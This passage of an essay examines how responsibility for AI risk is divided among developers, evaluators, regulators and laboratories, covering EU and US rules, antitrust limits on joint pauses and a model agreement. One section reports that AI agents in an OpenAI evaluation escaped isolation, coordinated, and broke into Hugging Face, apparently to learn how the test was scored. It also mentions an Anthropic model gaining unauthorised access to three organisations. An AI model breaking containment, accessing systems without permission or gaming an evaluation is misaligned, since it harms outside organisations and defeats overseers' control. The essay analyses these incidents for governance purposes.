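A programmer who writes one component may be unable to predict the whole system's effects. Hedlund and Persson therefore suggest giving some of the responsibility to AI experts as a profession, because together they know far more than any one of them. But no body can license AI experts or expel them for breaking its rules, as medical bodies can with doctors in many countries. On Collins's view, AI experts would have to organise before they could have a duty as a group. Individuals can still act, and Hedlund and Persson praise Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, for telling American and European legislators that the company knew its algorithms were causing harm. The Code's rule against retaliation would make it less risky for others to do the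 same.

### American promises and bills

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can ask a court to penalise companies that don't comply. The Act mainly requires disclosure, so a company can comply with a weak safety plan as long as it publishes and follows that plan.

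The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to hire auditors a month before they know the standards. Still, the deadlines make the promises easier to check, because anyone will be able to ask the six companies in January who their auditors are.

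Two companies have gone further by letting outsiders work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

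METR's first results suggest that this access is valuable but limited. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the company's own August risk report had understated the acceleration. An outsider reading only published documents would have struggled to establish this. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions prevent readers from judging whether the evidence supports METR's conclusion. The comparison with banks is also imperfect, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can give the bank orders, whereas METR can only report what it finds.

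A duty to warn can be useful even when the person who has it cannot correct the problem. In *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) separate identifying a risk from responding to it, and suggest that the law should recognise partial responsibilities of this kind. An assessor who notices a danger and does not report it would then be liable for that failure, while the company would remain responsible for removing the danger. The risk of being sued might make assessors more careful, but it could also discourage some from doing the work.

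Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would add legal powers. As Transformer explains in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what they ask of developers:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
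- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the banking model, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three was law in early December.

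### Does anyone hold a duty together?

Almost all of these duties fall on single bodies:

| Duty | Who has it | Does it bind? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help a company that turns a system into a high-risk one (AI Act) | The original provider | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply | Mainly national authorities |
| Agree in writing what help a supplier will give (AI Act) | The provider and its supplier | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply | Mainly national authorities |
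| Assess and reduce systemic risk (AI Act) | The provider of each model | Yes | The AI Office |
| Allocate responsibility for risk inside the company (Code) | Each company that signs | No, but it is a way to show compliance with the Act | The AI Office |
| Publish a safety framework and report incidents (California) | Each large developer | Yes | State officials |
| Form a safety team and hire an auditor (accord) | Each of six companies | No | Auditors that the companies hire |
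| Give assessors access | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Only through their own agreements | The assessors, subject to redactions |
| Accept evaluation by a new regulator (US bills) | Each developer covered | Not yet law | The new regulator |

The written agreement between a provider and its supplier comes closest to a joint duty, because neither can make it alone, but it covers only documents and technical help for one product. The accord has several signatories, but each of the six companies can meet its December deadline even if the other five miss theirs.

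No instrument in the table gives states a joint duty either, so none obliges the EU, the United States and China to prevent a disaster together. The EU's members do act as a collective agent when enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, because they have set up a common body to do it. They can regulate American and Chinese companies that sell models in Europe.

When each duty belongs to a single body, everyone knows whom to ask when something goes wrong, but nobody may be responsible for the total risk. Suppose ten companies each keep the chance that their model causes a catastrophe to 1% a year, which a regulator accepts as low enough. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6% a year. Every company has met its duty, but the public faces nearly ten times the risk the regulator accepted for one model. A regulator could set a limit for the whole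 industry, but it would then need a rule for dividing that limit among the companies.

Custers and colleagues want overlapping responsibilities instead of gaps, but they don't propose joint duties. They use "shared responsibility" to mean that each participant is responsible in proportion to its part, and they contrast this with collective responsibility. One of their suggestions is to presume that everyone involved in a technology is liable unless they can prove that they owed no duty of care. This would give each company a reason to find out what its suppliers and customers are doing, but it wouldn't make anyone responsible for the combined risk of ten separate models.

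### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tests this division of duties. During a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

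OpenAI had the clearest prior duty. It created the risk and could decide whether to run the agents, what they could access and when to stop them. It therefore met van de Poel and Sand's conditions of knowledge and control, at least for the general task of keeping a test from harming outsiders. To meet them, it didn't need to foresee which organisation the agents would attack.

OpenAI can be responsible for its agents even if they acted on their own. The philosopher Niël Conradie has examined a similar question about autonomous military systems. He imagines a commander who releases trained dogs into an area with no means of supervising them. If the dogs attack civilians, the commander is responsible, because releasing them that way was wrong. OpenAI's agents are more like dogs that escaped from a kennel than dogs that someone released, but OpenAI still has a duty to contain them, just as a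 kennel's owner has a duty to maintain the fence.

Conradie thinks most military systems will instead work inside a unit with its own way of making decisions. When a harm results from the unit's joint decisions and nobody controlled it, he blames the unit as a whole. The unit then has a stronger duty to improve, and its members have to carry the burdens of doing so, even those who aren't personally to blame. If OpenAI as an organisation was at fault, an engineer who did nothing wrong might still have to spend months rebuilding the test environment. That seems fair if the burden comes with the job, but it would be unfair to blame the engineer. Conradie's argument doesn't apply to the whole group of people who design, fund and use a technology, because they have no shared way of making decisions.

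The people who ran the evaluation had a duty to consider what agents trying to score well might do, watch for it, and stop the test if necessary. If they worked for OpenAI, these duties fall under the company's internal division of labour, which the Code is supposed to make explicit. The AI Act requires the model's provider to evaluate it, so outside evaluators would owe whatever their contract with the company required. They would surely also have a moral duty to warn Hugging Face if they saw the attack begin.

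Hugging Face had to protect its own systems and the people who rely on them, and it was better placed than anyone else to repair its own weaknesses. But it hadn't agreed to take part in the test and couldn't switch the agents off, so it would be wrong to shift OpenAI's duty to contain the agents onto Hugging Face.

Governments, like Jiang and Naumov's conference chair, had a duty to make sure that somebody was checking. In July the EU had rules on systemic risk, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. California required transparency, and the federal accord was two months away. So the public depended largely on OpenAI's own precautions.

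California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state considers an attack that occurred to be a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit concerns a past event, but it depends on what OpenAI should have done beforehand. If a court agrees with the state, it will have to explain which precautions were missing, and other developers will then know more about their own duties. A settlement might leave those duties unclear.

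The EU's inquiries are at an earlier stage. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported them in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient. It asked both companies for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The inquiries cover the Hugging Face break-in and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

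It isn't certain that the Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about its reach. *Deciphering the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists pre-market testing and development among the Act's exclusions. But providers must assess systemic risks from a model's development, and the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A test that was meant to stay inside a laboratory but got out doesn't clearly count as either excluded testing or real-world testing.

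If the exclusion applies, the Act's duties begin too late for harms of this kind. On its own, the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release would have the same weakness, because an agent can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule fits better because it concerns what a model does to third parties.

### A theorem about accountability

There is also a mathematical argument that responsibility can disappear when people and AI agents act together. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, ask whether one can always divide responsibility for an outcome among the participants, including the AI agents. They set four conditions:

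- Anyone who gets a share must have helped to cause the outcome.
- Nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
- At least one share must reach a fixed minimum.
- The shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem applies to groups in which influence runs in a loop through both people and AI agents. For example, a doctor might correct a program's treatment advice, and her corrections might change its later advice. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent with fractions of 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.72.

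Let *A* be the lowest score among the agents in the loop. Under further assumptions about how the agents choose their actions and how the loop settles down, Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no participant can foresee certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − *A*. In a loop of *n* participants, the shares then add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*). They can't reach 100% if

*A* > 1 − 1/*n*.

For a loop of three, the threshold is two-thirds. In one of Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples, a trading firm's least autonomous agent scores 0.621. The shares of responsibility can then total at most about 114%, so all of it can be assigned. If the score rises to 0.7, the limit falls to 90%, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. More audits won't help unless they make the agents less autonomous. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their results on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which checks that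 the model is consistent but doesn't show that real companies resemble it.

The foresight condition is the weak point. Suppose a driver races through a town knowing that this has a 5% chance of killing someone, and kills a pedestrian. Nobody else is to blame, but the condition limits the driver's share to 5%. The conditions therefore conflict even without AI. The limit of 1 − *A* is doubtful too. If a group of trading agents loses money on nine days out of ten, their supervisor can foresee a loss tomorrow without being able to predict any single trade. Tibebu and Shemtaga also acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

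The theorem wouldn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face unless people were part of the loop through which the agents influenced one another. It also concerns how to divide responsibility for an outcome, whereas a developer's duties begin before the agents act. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that setting an agent's rules and limits in advance is a way to fulfill a forward-looking duty. OpenAI could have had such a duty even if nobody could predict what any one of its 1,200 agents would do.

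## What would make these accounts usable?

A laboratory director who accepts that she and her rivals share a duty to prevent a disaster still needs to know what to do about it. Schulz argues that a duty can govern conduct only if the people who have to act can draw practical conclusions from it. When a member of the group is itself an organisation, its share is another collective duty, which it has to divide until particular people have something to do. So the five laboratories have to divide their duty twice, first among themselves and then among their staff.

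A regulator, company or scientific body would need seven items before it could act on a shared duty:

- Bearer: who has the duty, down to a person with the power to carry it out.
- Outcome: what they have to bring about or prevent.
- Trigger: the event that starts the duty.
- Shares: how much each member has to do or pay.
- Default rule: what the others have to do if a member doesn't do its share.
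- Check: who finds out whether the members are complying, and how.
- End: when the duty stops.

Real attempts at joint restraint have omitted some of these. Berg's committee said which experiments scientists should postpone and what would end the pause, but it had no inspections and no rule for defaults. The employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did not say what would trigger restraint.

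### Stating who is responsible for what

Researchers at the University of York have developed a method that helps specify the bearer and the outcome. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) analyses the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor can be an AI system, a person or an institution. The occurrence can be a decision, action or omission, or a consequence such as a collision. "Responsible" has four senses, adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A may have caused O, have a role-based task or duty concerning O, be legally liable for O, or be morally responsible for it. Users draw the actors and occurrences as a diagram and label each line between them with one of these senses.

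The responsibility that comes with a role is forward-looking. Porter and colleagues propose that when someone is assigned such a responsibility, the task should be clear, suited to the context, achievable, and compatible with the person's other duties. For example, a company shouldn't expect a driver to take over from a self-driving car instantly, or give an engineer a deadline she can meet only by neglecting safety.

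They demonstrate the method on an invented accident. An operator on shore is steering a crewless ship when the connection fails and the ship's AI takes over. Salt has covered the camera lenses, so the AI doesn't recognise another vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die in the collision. The diagram separates the operator, who couldn't send a signal but perhaps could have raised an alarm, from the owner, who could have had the cameras cleaned.

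*What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) uses the same concepts to look for missing or conflicting responsibilities while engineers are still designing a system. One of its diagrams gives a car's AI the task of watching for pedestrians and shows that people may blame the safety driver for intervening too late.

These examples show that the method can describe a complicated case, but not that organisations using it have fewer accidents. Porter and colleagues recommend that people who are planning ahead start with roles, but they didn't work through a case that way, and began instead with the causes of a collision that had already happened. Their three kinds of actor don't include unorganised groups, though they say they might add them. A diagram of the five laboratories would therefore show what each laboratory owes, but not what they owe together.

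### Agreeing on the tasks

A diagram doesn't help much if people disagree about who ought to have which task. The philosopher Doorn (2010), in *A procedural approach to distributing responsibilities in R&D networks*, suggests they can agree on a procedure without agreeing on a theory of responsibility. She takes the idea from John Rawls, who thought that citizens with different moral outlooks could each accept the same basic rules for their own reasons. Her procedure has two norms. It should include everyone with a reasonable stake and let them speak freely, and it should get participants to recognise others' views as legitimate.

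Doorn tried this with a project developing sensors to monitor patients with a chronic lung disease at home. She first interviewed 13 representatives of the project's partners, who raised issues such as who may see the data and how secure the system must be. Eight participants then assigned responsibility for these issues in a workshop, using software that kept their comments and votes anonymous. They did this twice, with a discussion in between.

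In the first round, the participants spread the tasks across the project, and some thought most of the issues fell outside it. In the second round, they counted most of the issues as part of the project and gave more of the work to its managers and clinical partners. Five of the eight argued from fair workloads, while others cared more about patients or getting things done. Participants with similar moral outlooks didn't reliably choose similar distributions, so a group may be able to divide tasks without settling its deeper disagreements.

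Doorn regards the convergence as genuine because the votes were anonymous. But participants could also have converged because it is easy to agree that somebody else should do the work, as Politi's junior cancer researchers did. The participants assigned tasks to parts of the project rather than to named people, which kept the discussion polite but left it unclear who was responsible. Doorn also acknowledges that one workshop can't show whether her procedure worked better than any other structured discussion would have.

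Patients had only a weak role in the project. Doorn thinks it is enough for someone to represent the people a technology affects. That may be reasonable for a home sensor, but the five laboratories could harm people who have never heard of them, and a representative the laboratories choose wouldn't be very independent.

### A duty for the five laboratories

Suppose that the disaster comes from a fault that tests can reveal, and that it follows if three or more laboratories release untested versions of their technology. The laboratories could write out a duty as follows:

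| Item | What the laboratories agree |
|---|---|
| Bearer | The five laboratories, which vote in a joint council. Each also names an executive who can stop a release. |
| Outcome | No laboratory releases a version until it has run 300 trials without the fault. |
| Trigger | The agreement takes effect when three laboratories have signed. It covers each version from the day that version first works. |
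| Shares | Each laboratory holds back its own untested versions. If all five sign, they pay 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 units towards the tests, in proportion to their budgets. |
| Default rule | If a laboratory doesn't pay, the others cover the gap, but none has to pay more than 20% of its budget in total, and the defaulter owes them the extra. If this isn't enough, the tests and the releases wait. |
| Check | An outside inspectorate runs the trials, visits without warning and publishes each result within 90 days. |
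| End | The duty ends for a version when it passes or the laboratory destroys it. The agreement expires after three years unless the council renews it, or earlier if a law requires the same test. |

A version that shows the fault in 1% of trials would fail this test about 95% of the time. The other laboratories can make up for a refusal by A within the 20% limit, but if B also refuses, the remaining three would have to pay a total of 28.6% of their budgets, which exceeds the limit.

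The trigger is less safe than it looks, because with only three signatories a single breach could cause the disaster. With four it would take two breaches, and with five it would take three. The first three signatories therefore have a strong reason to keep recruiting.

The philosophical accounts settle some of this. Smiley and Goodin explain why the duty should specify an outcome and not just a list of acts. Nearly everyone who accepts group duties agrees that each laboratory can have a duty. Once the laboratories have a council that votes, even Collins could accept that they have a duty together. Her dispute with Björnsson still matters before anyone has signed, because they disagree about whether the laboratories already share a duty or only have individual duties to organise.

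The other items are less complete. Philosophers have proposed several distribution rules but have no settled way to choose between them. If one laboratory defaults, Miller would usually let the others keep to their original shares, while Finley would have them do more and still hold the defaulter to what it owes. Hindriks holds that people must contribute only if the prospect of success is good enough, but doesn't specify how good. Van de Poel and Sand require whoever is responsible to monitor the process, but don't explain how an outsider could verify that they are doing it. The accounts contain very little on when a continuing duty ends, except that nobody has to rescue a child who is already safe. None of them provides a way to choose figures such as 300 trials, 20% or 90 days.

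### Can rivals legally agree to this?

The duty involves an agreement between competitors not to sell something, which is risky under American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Under the rule of reason, courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering any justification, and these normally include agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might treat a joint pause in AI development this way.

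Filling in the seven items makes this problem worse. Felstead points out that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also prove that the companies made an agreement. Even a court that applied the rule of reason might not accept safety as a defence. When a society of engineers argued that competition on price would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers.

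The design of the duty can reduce the risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a company's model fails a safety test, the company should pause work on it and its rivals should pause work on similar models, so one company's failure holds back another's product. Under the laboratories' duty, B can still release a version that has passed even if A's has failed, which makes the duty more like a product standard. But the three-signature condition that triggers the duty is still a problem, since it is good evidence that each laboratory held back because the others did.

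The laboratories could begin with less risky forms of cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several, including joint tests and shared accident reports, and cites a pilot in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models. These activities don't obviously limit anyone's output, though exchanging sensitive information can still raise antitrust concerns.

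Official guidance would also help. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) withdrew their antitrust guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to the FTC, this left companies without guidance. The agencies have since asked for advice on new guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants them to include a safe harbour (a defined area of protection) for cooperation on AI safety. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ* recommends against any safe harbours.

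Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. The laboratories could send the department the table above, but a favourable letter wouldn't stop state attorneys general or customers from suing. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy, but he considers this the least likely option in the near term.

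### Rules that suit the largest laboratory

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration responded, in effect, that the companies wanted protection from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a "ruse". One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

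This objection is a good reason to refuse a broad exemption, but a weaker reason to refuse a narrow duty with safeguards. Laboratory A could abuse the agreement by designing a test that its own product passes easily, or one that new companies can't afford. The laboratories can make this harder by letting the inspectorate set the test, charging each company according to its budget, admitting newcomers on the same terms and publishing the results. The expiry date also helps, because A would have to persuade the council to renew a rule that had become a barrier to entry. But if the largest laboratories dominate the council, someone outside it should decide on renewal.

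### Who should assign the duties?

Even a fair agreement leaves private companies deciding how much risk the public should bear. The political philosopher Ted Lechterman studies this as a problem of dividing moral labour between the state, companies and individuals. His *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor* describes two opposing views. On the traditional view, principles of justice and democracy apply to society's main institutions and only indirectly to companies. AI developers then have no duty to promote justice or seek democratic input, and if they try, they may be illegitimately taking over a public responsibility. On the other view, AI is becoming so entangled with social life that these principles should apply directly to models or to the people who build them.

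Lechterman argues that the traditional division of labour needs at least a major upgrade. He sets out the choice that a theory would have to settle, but doesn't offer a procedure that a regulator could test. The philosopher Thomas Ferretti comes closer to practical advice. In *An institutionalist approach to AI ethics*, he argues that government regulation should take priority over self-regulation. He explains in Justice Everywhere's *Public-private collaboration in the governance of AI* that governments can settle controversial questions democratically, enforce rules more reliably and coordinate better. If governments fail, Ferretti argues, companies should first help to improve the public rules, and may regulate themselves only when that isn't possible.

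That seems the right order for the five laboratories. They shouldn't release untested products while they wait for a law, but a law should replace their agreement once it passes. However, if they follow Ferretti's advice and help lawmakers write the rules, they will find it hard to avoid being accused of regulatory capture. Publishing everything they give to lawmakers would let others check it. A national government also has little democratic authority over risks to people abroad, so the inspectorate should at least hear from those people.

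Assigning duties to institutions also protects individuals from taking on too much. Ferretti notes that a division of moral labour frees people from constantly worrying about whether they are doing right. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* develops the related idea that institutions should fairly assign responsibility to individuals, in addition to the responsibility people already have. Fairness matters here because an institution can assign someone an impossible task.

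In 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent, but Porter and colleagues object that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. Their four criteria could help the laboratories avoid a similar outcome. The executive who can stop a release shouldn't also earn a bonus for releasing on time, and an engineer who reports a fault shouldn't have to persuade the whole industry to act on it.

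### Studies that could fill the blanks

The choice between default rules is the easiest to test. Researchers could give groups of five players unequal sums of money, a share for each to pay, and a target that the group must reach to avoid losing the money they have left, as in Milinski's game. Everyone would know the default rule beforehand. In some groups, players who had paid their shares would owe nothing more. In others, they would have to cover any shortfall up to a limit, and defaulters would have to repay them. In a third set, they would have to cover the shortfall but would not be repaid. If Cohen was right that people give less when they expect others to make up the difference, defaults should be most common in the third set.

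Such a study would need to be much larger than Milinski's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 75%, researchers would need about 58 groups, or 290 people, for each rule. Results from students playing for a few euros might not transfer to companies with billions at stake, but a rule that failed in the study would be a poor choice for their laboratories.

Each of the other blanks needs a different kind of study:

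- Bearer: researchers could hide ten missing or conflicting tasks in a project plan and give it to many safety teams. If teams using the York diagrams found more of them than teams using their usual methods, companies would have a reason to adopt the diagrams.
- Trigger: evaluators from different laboratories could read the same 30 test reports and judge separately whether each one meets a proposed trigger. Frequent disagreement would mean that the trigger is too vague.
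- Shares: researchers could randomly assign research networks either to Doorn's procedure or to an ordinary meeting of the same length, then see a year later which tasks people had done. This would also answer Doorn's question about whether the procedure itself makes a difference.
- Check: a referee could arrange mock breaches, in which staff try to get a harmless dummy product past the inspectors. Even if the inspectors caught all 20, they could be 95% confident only that they catch more than about 86% of such breaches.
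- End: historians could compare past research pauses that had a stated end condition with others that didn't, and find out how long each lasted and whether anyone continued the work in secret. They would need to search the records of funders and journals for pauses that quietly failed.

How many trials are enough depends on how much risk people should have to accept and for what benefit, which experiments can't determine. Public bodies could put the question to panels of ordinary citizens in several countries, as Browne suggests for the structural effects of technology. Each panel would see what 100, 300 or 1,000 trials would cost and how likely each number is to miss the fault. If the panels chose similar numbers, the inspectorate could use them with more authority than the laboratories have. If the numbers differed widely, the laboratories would have to decide whether to follow the strictest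 panel or release a product in some countries before others.
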